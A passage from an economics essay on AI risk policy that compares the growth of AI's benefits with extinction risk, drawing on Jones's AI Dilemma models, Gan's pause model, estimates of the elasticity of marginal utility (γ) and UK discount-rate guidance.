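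These figures can't be compared with earlier ones, because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. Adoption grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025 on the old question (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), and 42 percent in eleven months on the new one.

Firms also count as using AI even if they use it only a little. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses. It found that 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully built it into their core operations. Programme graduates are hardly typical, but the gap is probably wider among other firms.

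Slow adoption could raise or lower *b* over time. Few firms could make good use of a new model released today, so its early benefits would be small, and a release in ten years might bring more. But firms will meanwhile get more out of the models they already have, and they tend to take the most valuable uses first. By the time the society releases a riskier model, cheap and safe ones may already provide much of the benefit it could have offered.

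Diminishing returns within a single year favour the gradual schedules above, but they don't make *b* fall over time, because a society that waits still has all its projects available.

### Why revenue and benchmark scores are poor guides

The revenue of AI companies has grown fast, but its growth is a poor measure of g_b because revenue leaves out most of the benefit. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that Americans got about 97 billion dollars of surplus from generative AI in 2024, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about 7 billion dollars from it in the United States. Revenue will also rise with no change in the benefit if the companies learn to charge more, and it may fall while the benefit grows if competition forces prices down.

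Sales can also rise because customers make worse choices. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports field experiments in online retail, checked for this using product returns and reviews. It found no sign that the extra sales had left customers less satisfied, but describes this evidence as imperfect.

Benchmark scores measure the benefit less directly than revenue does. A benchmark tests how well a model does a set of selected tasks, so it is more like the top row of the table, where output rose seventeenfold, than the bottom row, where it rose by 30 percent. Most scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so their growth rate depends on how hard the test was. Neither revenue nor benchmark scores measure risk.

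### Bottlenecks hold back the benefits, perhaps more than the risks

Charles Jones, whose estimate of the value of avoiding risk appeared earlier, has worked out what such bottlenecks would do to a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as the product of many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. In their model the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3. Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that now make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. GDP would be multiplied by

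$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. Infinitely good software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent, or by 2 percent if σ were 0.5. If AI became infinitely good at half of all paid work, which is about a third of GDP, GDP would rise by only 18 percent, but it would more than triple if σ were 0.75. Demirer and colleagues separately estimated σ at 0.25 for software production, which supports a low value in at least one industry.

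The formula also implies that the gains come late. With σ at 0.3, automating a third of the economy adds 18 percent to GDP, two thirds adds 60 percent, and 95 percent adds about 260 percent. The second third is worth more than twice as much as the first, so if both carried the same risk, *b* would rise as automation spread. History fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, and had only used better machines for tasks already automated, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

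AI's risks may arrive before its benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if an economy is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software would add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If Jones is right, a unit of risk brings unusually little benefit now, which is a good reason to save the allowance.

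It is much less clear how long a society would have to wait. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Jones expects a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come much earlier than Jones allows, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Growth that fast would raise *b*, but it would also raise consumption.

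### A late start with more compute

Gan's model follows an AI company through the 18-month sprint in the AI Futures Project's example, with the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to research on stronger models, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model, but nobody knows how productive that research is. A regulator nevertheless promises that the hazard across three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, since a foreign rival would otherwise catch up.

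The company can keep both promises because its computing power grows while it waits. Let *K*(*t*) be its computing power at time *t*, *G* the rate at which that grows, and *x*₀ the share that goes to capability research at full speed. If the company starts τ months late, it can use a smaller share and still have exactly as much research compute at each stage *u* of development as it would have had:

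$$x_0\, e^{-G\tau} K(\tau + u) = x_0\, K(u)$$

After waiting a year, the company has four times as much compute. It can then follow the original path, one year late, with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for customers or safety.

Gan uses this to build a policy that puts all compute into safety research for the first 12 months. The company then repeats the full-speed path and puts all leftover compute into safety too, so customers get nothing until month 30. They still lose only 13 percent of the value of services over five years, because most of that value comes late, when models are better and compute is plentiful. At full speed, services over five years are worth 13.65 times as much as services over two.

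Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's figure of about 40 percent for the risk under a good regime. Even with no safeguards, the last model's hazard from merely being in operation would be 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs to halve it nearly six times. No policy can do that within the deadline if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value. The policy above works down to 69 percent, where it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At the fitted value it leaves 2 percent, and cheaper versions leave more:

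| Policy | Five-year services lost | Risk at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 75% |
| Wait 7.5 months, then replay with 40% of compute for safety | 4.1% | 8% |
| Wait 12 months, then replay with 5% for safety (breaks the ceiling) | 4.7% | 9% |
| Wait 12 months, then replay with all spare compute for safety | 13% | 2% |

Gan does not convert risk into services or account for a catastrophe ending them. Dividing the gain in services by the added risk still gives a rough idea of how much benefit each unit of risk brings in this scenario. Raising the risk from 2 to 8 percent gains customers about 9 percent of five-year services, or 1.5 percent per point of risk. Raising it from 8 to 75 percent gains them another 4 percent, or 0.06 percent per point, roughly one twenty-fifth as much.

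The scenario also shows why the growth of *b* depends on what a society does as time passes. At full speed, the value of monthly services rises about ninefold over the 18 months, but the monthly hazard rises about 255-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.2. Each unit of hazard therefore comes with less than a twentieth as much in services at the end as at the start. If the company instead kept its first model and gave the same share of its growing compute to customers, the value of services would double every year with no increase in hazard, because hazard in Gan's formula depends on which model is running, not on how many copies are running. This assumption seems to favor waiting.

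A year-long pause at the start that moves research compute into safety cuts the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. But delay could raise the risk if safety research turned out to be useless. In that case, an early pause could still help slightly, because the company would then race through the more dangerous levels with more compute, but a pause after month 12.8 would raise the risk. Limits that slow the company down throughout would raise it by 5 percentage points, since each model would be in use for longer. Pausing later is clearly better than pausing at the start only if safety research gets more productive as models improve and earlier findings also go out of date. If productivity triples and half of the old knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is month 9.

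Two of Gan's assumptions matter most here. The first is that compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does, although a company with no customers for 30 months might struggle to pay for compute that doubles every six months. The second is the numbers, which are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not estimates. Like the AI Futures Project's cap, Gan's monthly ceiling only loosely limits the total risk. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

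### A range for g_b

A defensible range for g_b over the next twenty years is 2 to 10 percent a year, with a middle value of about 6 percent. This range is a judgement, and it assumes that the risk of a given step stays the same.

The bottom of the range assumes that AI's benefits grow only as fast as the economy. The top comes from the computer industry, where Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. For the middle, suppose that AI automates one third of the economy now and another third in twenty years, at the same risk each time. The second step is worth a little over twice as much as the first, which is growth of about 4 percent a year. Economic growth of 2 percent a year brings the total to 6 percent a year.

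The growth rates in the recent data are much higher, but the technology started from almost nothing. At 58 percent a year, consumer surplus would grow more than 9,000-fold in twenty years.

The true value of *b* could also lie outside the range. Safety research that halved the risk of a given step every ten years would add about 7 points to it. But *b* could fall if each step is more dangerous than the last, as on Gan's full-speed path.

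## How quickly does extra benefit lose value as people grow richer?

Extra consumption loses value at γ times the rate at which people grow richer, so a society needs a value for γ to judge whether benefits that grow 6 percent a year justify waiting. The table shows what an extra 100 dollars is worth to people 2, 10 and 55 times as rich as someone today. Each figure is the sum that would give the person today the same gain in wellbeing.

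| Times as rich | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $71 | $50 | $35 | $25 |
| 10 | $32 | $10 | $3.16 | $1 |
| 55 | $13 | $1.82 | $0.25 | $0.03 |

Consumption that grows 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years and rises 55-fold in 200. At 10 percent a year, the same increases take 7 and 40 years. Raising γ from 0.5 to 2 cuts the value of an extra 100 dollars to about a third for a person twice as rich, and to about 1/400 for a person 55 times as rich. A disagreement about γ that matters little while growth is slow can therefore determine the conclusion if AI makes growth fast.

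### One number for three jobs

Economists use γ to measure how much people dislike risk, how reluctant they are to shift consumption from one year to another, and how much a society minds inequality between people. The constant-elasticity formula uses the same curve for all three.

Suppose a person has an even chance of consuming 40,000 or 80,000 dollars next year. If γ is 0, only the average matters, and the gamble is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 60,000 dollars. If γ is 1, the equivalent guaranteed amount falls to 56,600 dollars, and if γ is 2, to 53,300.

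γ determines the return a person needs before saving a dollar. If consumption grows 2 percent a year and the person has no pure time preference, that return is 2 percent when γ is 1 and 4 percent when γ is 2.

For inequality, suppose a government takes money from one person and gives it to someone half as rich. The transfer raises total wellbeing as long as waste and administration use up less than half of it if γ is 1, or less than three quarters if γ is 2.

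One person's answers to these questions need not match. A student may insure a phone against theft and still be willing to live on very little for five years before earning a good salary. Someone careful with their own money may think large differences in income are fair. Economists have more complicated formulas that use separate numbers for risk and timing, partly because a single γ fits financial markets badly. In the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, commissioned by the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the extra return that investors get for holding UK shares at about 5 percent a year. The standard model with an ordinary γ predicts a very low premium for risk, and adding the chance of rare economic disasters raises it to only 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Explaining share prices through γ alone would require a much larger γ.

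Attitudes to risk also vary with the size of the risk. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* attributes this to the cost of changing some purchases, such as a home. After a moderate loss of income, a family keeps its house and cuts everything else sharply, whereas after a large loss it moves and spreads the cuts more widely. People are therefore more averse to moderate swings in income than to large ones, so a γ estimated from moderate swings will be too high for the large, slow changes that matter for the allowance.

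The relevant attitude depends on who receives the later benefits. Over twenty years, most of the people who would gain from waiting are already alive, so their willingness to shift their own consumption over time matters. When the gains go to later generations, the relevant γ is the one that measures aversion to inequality. Attitudes to risk matter mainly when the growth rate of consumption is uncertain.

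The dislike of inequality that supports helping the poor also favours people alive now, because they are expected to be poorer than future generations. A choice of γ can therefore be checked against what it implies for redistribution today. If γ is 2 and people in the future will be ten times as rich, there is a case for spending the allowance early. By the same reasoning, a government should take 100 dollars from a rich person whenever more than 1 dollar of it would reach someone with a tenth of the income. Few people who favour a high γ for the future support taxes or foreign aid on that scale. They may be right about the future and wrong about taxes, but they can't consistently hold both views with the same γ.

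The meaning of γ between people is also ambiguous. It may describe only how much less a richer person gets from an extra dollar, or it may also include a judgement that gains to worse-off people matter more even when the gain in wellbeing is the same. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, would leave that judgement out and use a lower γ.

### What people's choices and answers imply

Groom and Maddison, in *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK*, used four methods that infer γ from behaviour. One of them starts from income tax. Assume that Parliament sets tax rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. If *a* is the share of income that a person pays in tax and *m* is the rate on the last pound earned, then

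$$\gamma = \frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-a)}$$

If someone pays 20 percent of their income in tax and 30 percent on the last pound, the implied γ is 1.6. A flat tax, where the two rates are equal, implies a γ of exactly 1, because at that value losing the same percentage of income reduces everyone's wellbeing by the same amount. The weak point is the assumption that Parliament sets taxes so that everyone loses the same wellbeing, since it also sets them to win elections and to preserve people's incentive to work.

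Another method measures how consumption growth responds to interest rates. If the rate rises by one percentage point, consumption growth should rise by 1/γ points, so a weak response means a high γ. Of the remaining two methods, one estimates how fast the value of extra money falls from how spending on particular goods responds to both income and price. The other uses insurance, where people pay more than their expected loss to avoid a risk.

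Pooling the results gave a central estimate of 1.5 for γ, with a confidence interval that excluded 1. Groom and Maddison found no significant difference between the methods. This is the best available evidence that a single value of γ can serve several purposes, but it is not conclusive, because a test on a few noisy estimates can easily miss a real difference. Studies in other settings often find weaker responses to interest rates, which would put γ at 2 or more.

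Evidence from working hours suggests a lower γ. A worker keeps adding hours until the wage, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, no longer outweighs the burden of another hour. If the wage doubles and γ is 1, each dollar is worth half as much at the higher consumption, so the two changes cancel and hours stay the same. If γ is 2, each dollar is worth only a quarter as much, so the worker cuts back. The cut is 16 percent if the burden of an extra hour rises with the square of the hours worked.

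Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, derived a formula for γ that uses the measured responses of hours to income and to wages. In an earlier version of the paper, Chetty applied it to 33 studies and got an average γ of about 1. A value above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply after a wage rise than any of the studies found.

Working may itself make people want to spend more, for example on meals out and commuting, so they might keep up their hours even if γ is high. Chetty put a bound on this effect using data on how people's consumption changes when chance events change how much they work. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) avoids the need for that estimate by using people's choices among payments that depend on uncertain events, but labour surveys don't have the data this requires.

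Happiness surveys measure wellbeing directly instead of inferring it from choices. In *The marginal utility of income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 to find the curve that best related income to reported happiness. Their estimates of γ ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26, and hardly differed between subgroups of the population.

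This method's estimate of γ will be too high if people use the happiness scale unevenly, so that going from 8 to 9 is a bigger improvement in wellbeing than going from 3 to 4. Reported happiness would then level off with income faster than wellbeing does. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

A more serious worry is that happiness may depend on how people's incomes compare with their neighbours'. If so, a survey taken in one year would capture the pleasure of being richer than other people, which disappears when everybody gets richer together. Growth would then raise wellbeing less than the surveys suggest, and extra consumption in a rich future might matter even less than a γ of 1.26 implies.

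*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 economists who specialise in discounting about the rate at which governments should discount future benefits. More than three quarters found a rate of 2 percent acceptable, before any adjustment for risk. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes their answers on pure time preference: the most common was zero, the median 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. If consumption grows at 1.5 percent, a discount rate of 2 percent implies a γ of 1 with time preference at 0.5 percent, or 1.33 with time preference at zero. These inferences are rough, because most of the experts did not use the simple formula to reach their recommended rate.

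### The British government's value

The *Green Book*, the British Treasury's manual for deciding whether public projects are worth their cost, discounts later benefits at a yearly rate that depends partly on γ. At the start of 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* set γ at 1 for discounting. The Treasury used 1.3 for weighting gains to rich and poor people alive at the same time, although the standard formula uses a single γ for both.

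Freeman and Groom's review, finished in June 2026, put the plausible range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both purposes.

| | Guidance at the start of 2026 | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| γ for comparing dates | 1 | 1.25 |
| γ for comparing rich and poor people today | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth of consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
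| Adjustment for project risk (previously for catastrophes) | 1% | 1% |
| Discount rate for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% |

The recommended figures add up to 2.875 percent, which Freeman and Groom rounded to 3 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and guidance from other countries. The higher γ and the lower growth forecast nearly cancel, since their product is 1.875 percent, compared with 2 percent before. Most of the fall in the rate comes from the adjustment for disasters.

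The government announced in its November budget that it would cut the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The 3 percent rate alone doesn't determine γ, because the rate also depends on forecast growth and the two adjustments.

With Freeman and Groom's values, a society would be justified in saving its risk allowance if *b* grew by more than about 2.4 percent a year (0.5 percent for time preference and 1.875 for falling marginal utility). The middle estimate of 6 percent is well above that. But most of that threshold comes from the forecast that consumption will grow 1.5 percent a year, which an AI boom could make badly wrong. Freeman and Groom say that a standard discount rate is unsuitable for projects that might change the growth rate of the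 whole economy, and recommend working out the effect on wellbeing directly instead.

### Should γ be observed or chosen?

Economists disagree about whether a government should infer γ from people's behaviour or choose it on ethical grounds. The best argument for using behaviour is that a government acts for the public, and people's choices show which trade-offs they accept. An economist who prefers a γ of 2 has no more authority on fairness than anyone else.

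If *b* grows more slowly than safe investments, a society could spend its risk allowance now, invest the proceeds and leave future people better off than if it had waited, whatever it thinks about fairness. For the same reason, γ doesn't affect the choice of a single country that can borrow abroad. The argument is weaker for the whole world, because investing enough to matter would lower the return.

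Interest rates are an unreliable guide to γ. In June 2026, British government bonds maturing in 10 to 40 years paid between 1.7 and 2.2 percent above inflation. With Freeman and Groom's figures for growth, time preference and disasters, those yields imply a γ between 1.1 and 1.5, or between 0.8 and 1.1 without the disaster adjustment. If yields fell below zero, the same calculation would give a negative γ, which would mean people value an extra dollar more as they grow richer. Freeman and Groom attribute earlier gaps between bond yields and the official rate partly to central banks' bond purchases, which don't reflect anyone's view of future generations.

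The best argument for choosing γ on ethical grounds is that people's saving and insurance choices don't show what they think they owe to strangers. Saving for retirement shows how people weigh their own future against their own present, and buying insurance shows how they feel about their own losses. People who will be born in 2060 also cannot take part in today's markets. In a submission to the British review, CETEx, a research centre, added that market rates are a sound guide only under perfect competition, and that market failures are widespread in a world affected by climate change.

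Evidence from behaviour still leaves an ethical choice, because taxes, working hours and share prices imply different values of γ, and someone has to decide which is relevant to future generations. But an ethical choice that ignores the evidence can also go wrong, because how much a richer person benefits from another dollar is partly a matter of fact. It seems best to start from the γ of about 1.25 estimated from evidence on wellbeing, and to use a higher value only to give extra priority to the worse off. Most experts in Drupp's survey also wanted to use both empirical and ethical arguments, although they put more weight on the ethical ones.

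A reasonable working range for the elasticity of marginal utility is 1 to 1.5, with 2 as a high alternative. If *b* grows 6 percent a year and ρ is 1 percent, the whole range favours saving when consumption grows 2 percent a year and spending early when it grows 8 percent. At 4 percent growth the break-even elasticity is 1.25, so lower values favour saving and higher values favour spending early.

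All of this evidence comes from today's incomes. Nobody has observed how people value an extra dollar in a society where average consumption is $2 million per person per year, so the bottom row of the first table is an extrapolation whatever the value of γ.

### When some people stay poor

So far we have assumed that everyone consumes the average. Now suppose that everyone consumes 40,000 dollars today but only half get richer. After fifteen years, half still consume 40,000 dollars and the other half consume about 226,000. The average has risen 8 percent a year, to 133,000 dollars, as in the earlier example where it was better to spend the allowance at the start.

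A unit of risk yields 100 dollars per person if used now, or 448 dollars per person if used in year 15, and ρ is again 1 percent. The value of saving the unit until year 15, in today's dollars, depends on who gets the money.

| Who receives the benefit in year 15 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical person with average consumption | $116 | $64 | $35 |
| Everyone equally | $227 | $207 | $199 |
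| Everyone in proportion to consumption | $116 | $83 | $68 |
| Only the richer half | $68 | $29 | $12 |

If everyone gets an equal share of the money, saving the unit is worth 207 dollars rather than 64 when γ is 1.5, and waiting becomes the better choice. The value also barely depends on γ. Half of the money goes to people no richer than they are today, so the unit is worth at least 193 dollars however high γ is. Using the average obscures this because it treats the poorer half as if they shared in the growth.

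The result reverses if the benefits follow existing wealth. When each person's gain is proportional to their consumption, saving is worth 83 dollars with γ at 1.5, less than the 100 dollars available now. If the richer half gets all the benefits, saving is worth only 29 dollars. Who gains depends on the kind of benefit, since a cheap medicine may reach both halves about equally, while higher profits go mostly to people who own shares.

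Inequality alone doesn't change the answer. If rich and poor people both got 8 percent richer every year and the split of the benefits between them stayed the same, an extra dollar would lose value equally fast for everyone, and the calculation for the typical person would be right. The case for saving gets stronger only if poorer people grow richer more slowly than rich people, or if they receive a larger share of later benefits than of early ones.

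The second of these could matter a lot between countries. Suppose AI benefits people in rich countries first and people in poor countries later. If γ is 1.25, a dollar is worth 18 times as much to someone who consumes 4,000 dollars a year as to someone who consumes 40,000. A high γ, which normally favours spending early, would then favour waiting until more of the benefit could reach poor people.

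Using the median person instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60 percent of people stay at 40,000 dollars while average consumption grows as before. The median person is then no richer in year 15 than today. With γ at 1.5, the saved unit is worth 386 dollars when calculated for the median person and 64 dollars when calculated for the average person. If everyone receives an equal share, the correct figure is 240 dollars. Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury think carefully about whether to use the median or the average as its reference for welfare weights.

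A strong objection to saving the allowance for people who will still be poor is that a rich society could simply help them. In the two-group example, a 1 percent tax on the richer half's consumption would give each person in the poorer half about 2,250 dollars, five times as much as the saved unit of risk would. Saving it for them makes sense only if the richer half will not pay such a tax, or if the later benefit is something money could not otherwise buy, like a new medicine.

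## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

A cap on the probability of catastrophe makes risk scarce but doesn't account for what a catastrophe would destroy. Some economists instead set no limit on risk and ask whether the extra wellbeing from faster growth is worth the chance of losing everyone's future. The answer still depends on γ, because people who gain little from further consumption have little reason to risk their lives for it.

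Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a simple model. Each year that AI runs, it raises growth to 10 percent and has a chance δ of killing everyone. If people survive until they switch it off, growth and risk both stop, and their consumption stays constant forever. The only decision is how many years, *T*, to run it.

### When to switch AI off

After *T* years of growth at rate *g*, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). If being dead counts as zero wellbeing, expected wellbeing is proportional to

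$$e^{-\delta T}\; u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

Running AI for slightly longer costs a chance δ of losing *u*(*c*), all of a person's yearly wellbeing. In return, consumption rises by a further fraction *g*, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is marginal utility. People should stop when the cost and the gain are equal, and rearranging gives the stopping rule:

$$v(c) \equiv \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

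Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. The usual value of a life, 10 million dollars, comes to 250,000 dollars a year for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. Consumption is about 40,000 dollars a year, so *v*(*c*) is about 6. For people in the United States today, then, a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth taking only if it permanently raises consumption by more than about 6 percent.

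The rule does not include population size or time preference, because a larger population or a longer future makes extinction worse and a permanent rise in consumption more valuable in the same proportion.

To use the rule, Jones had to change the utility function. In the standard formula, wellbeing is negative whenever γ is above 1, so death, at zero, would be better than any life. Adding a constant, ū, fixes this:

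$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The constant ū doesn't affect marginal utility, so it doesn't change the earlier comparisons between dates. When γ is above 1, ū is the upper limit that wellbeing approaches as consumption grows. He chose ū so that a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption today.

If today's consumption is the unit and γ is 2, then ū is 7 and *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1, so doubling consumption raises the value of a life-year from 6 to 13. Someone twice as rich gets only slightly more wellbeing from a year of life (6.5 instead of 6), but an extra 1 percent of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as before. Offsetting the same risk of death therefore takes about twice as large a percentage gain in consumption. When γ is 1, doubling consumption raises the value of a life-year only from 6 to 6.7.

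When γ is below 1, the value of a life-year falls as people get richer. As a result, at γ = 0.5 and a hazard of 1 percent a year, people should never switch AI off. Expected wellbeing keeps rising forever, even though the chance that anyone is still alive falls toward zero.

### Forty years of growth, or four

At a hazard of 1 percent a year, *g*/δ is 10, so people should run AI until a life-year is worth 10 years of consumption. The table lists Jones's results for γ of 1, 2 and 3, along with results from the same rule for two values inside the working range of 1 to 1.5.

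| γ | Years AI runs | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13.5 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The top row stands out because with γ at 1 the value of a life-year rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Raising that value from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, whereas American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Moving γ from 1 to 1.25 cuts the accepted risk from a third to an eighth, and the evidence on γ can barely distinguish those two values.

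If γ is at least 1, people should not run AI at all at a hazard of 2 percent a year, because *g*/δ is then 5 and a life-year is already worth 6. The dividing line is a hazard of 1.67 percent a year. Even with γ at 1, the best running time falls abruptly near that line, from 40 years at 1 percent to under 7 years at 1.5 percent and zero at 1.67 percent. Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", and no better estimates exist, so the years in the table illustrate how the rule works and are not predictions.

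The hazard a person would accept also depends on how much they consume. If γ is 2, someone with half the average consumption values a life-year at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone with twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. Poor people have more to gain from growth, which matters when the people who decide how fast to build AI are rich.

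### The first doublings are worth the most risk

The same utility function shows how much extinction risk each further doubling of consumption is worth. Suppose people can either keep their current consumption, *c*, or double it immediately and permanently by taking a one-off risk of extinction. The largest risk they should accept is 1 − *u*(*c*)/*u*(2*c*).

| Rise in consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
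|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 10.4% | 8.9% | 7.7% |
| From 2 to 4 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| From 4 to 8 | 8.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| From 8 to 16 | 7.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| From 1 to infinity | 100% | 25% | 14% |

With γ at 2, each doubling is worth about half as much risk as the one before, and the first is worth more than all the later ones combined. With γ at 1, the fourth doubling is worth three quarters as much risk as the first. So unless γ is close to 1, a society that intends to take risk for growth should take most of it while still fairly poor.

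This same effect favoured spending an allowance early. The percentage gain that people need in return for each point of risk is *v*(*c*), and when γ is above 1 it rises by a little more than (γ − 1)g_c a year. The case for saving the allowance required AI's benefits to outpace the economy by almost the same margin.

The model cannot show when to take the risk, though, because it leaves out the passage of time. All the growth and all the risk arrive at the moment of decision, and *T* measures how intensively people use AI. Nobody in the model can wait for a safer system, because the ratio of growth to risk is fixed, and the economy does not grow without AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk, and says his calculations apply once nothing more can be done to lower it.

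The model has no fixed allowance either. People take as much risk as the growth is worth to them, whether that comes to 2 percent or 33 percent. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, a 1 percent allowance would run out after one year, which is earlier than the best stopping time in every row of the first table. With γ at 1.5, the society would give up seven more years of growth that are worth the danger by its own preferences. A cap that tight needs some other justification, such as distrust of the estimates or a belief that extinction is worse than the model assumes.

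### One gamble, with infinite consumption as the prize

A second model in the same paper puts the dates back in. If people adopt AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ. Otherwise consumption grows 10 percent a year for ever, where it would have grown 2 percent without AI. Future wellbeing counts for 2 percent less each year, half of that because 1 percent of people die annually. The largest risk worth taking is

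$$\delta^{*} = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}}$$

where each *U* is the total discounted wellbeing in that future. Jones also tried the most extreme benefit possible, a singularity that makes everyone infinitely rich on the first day. The rows for 1.25 and 1.5 again apply his formula to the working range.

| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
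| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little when wellbeing has a ceiling. For γ above 1, the cutoff in the last column is

$$\delta^{*} = \frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)\,v(c_0)} \times \frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)\,g_0/r}$$

where *g*₀ is growth without AI and *r* is the 2 percent discount rate. The first fraction is the distance from today's wellbeing to the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. With γ at 2 it is one seventh, since wellbeing today is 6 and the ceiling is 7. The second fraction allows for ordinary growth, which would carry people part of the way to the ceiling anyway. At 2 percent growth it is one half, and half of a seventh is 7.1 percent.

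The business school magazine Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones saying that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is close to true when γ is 2 or 3. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death, a result Jones finds unappealing.

Patience lowers the cutoff when γ is above 1. If the discount rate falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it goes to zero as the discount rate does. In the first model the length of the future made no difference, because without AI people never got any richer. Here they get rich in the end either way, so AI only speeds up the journey, while extinction destroys everything that comes after it. (Benefits that lengthen lives are a different matter, and raise the cutoffs a great deal.)

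All these figures come from the 2023 working paper. Jones's August 2025 slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* summarise the findings of the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), with somewhat lower numbers. They give 33 percent for γ = 1 and "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The slides don't list the assumptions behind those numbers, so it is unclear what changed. Jones would probably now give a lower figure than the working paper's 4.9 percent at γ = 2. Both sets of figures fall steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2.

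### If people can pause first

Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds ordinary growth and the option of a pause, two of the things missing from the first model.

AI is much less attractive if the economy would grow 2 percent a year without it. With γ just above 1, the best running time at a hazard of 1 percent falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, AI that brings 10 percent growth is no longer worth running, because it adds only 8 points of growth and extinction would destroy a future in which people would have grown richer anyway.

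To model a pause, Houlden assumed that AI brings 30 percent growth and that its hazard starts at 1 percent a year. Each year of pause, spent on safety research, cuts the hazard by 10 or 20 percent. The first version of the post found a pause worthwhile only when γ was low. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his program return a local optimum instead of the global one, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses where the original table had none.

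If the hazard falls at 10 percent a year and ρ is 1 percent, the best pause in this model lasts about 24 years, whether γ is 1.5 or 2. The pause also lets people run AI for longer with less total risk.

| | Years AI runs | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.5, no pause | 4.2 | 4.1% |
| γ = 1.5, 24-year pause | 18 | 1.6% |
| γ = 2, no pause | 1.1 | 1.1% |
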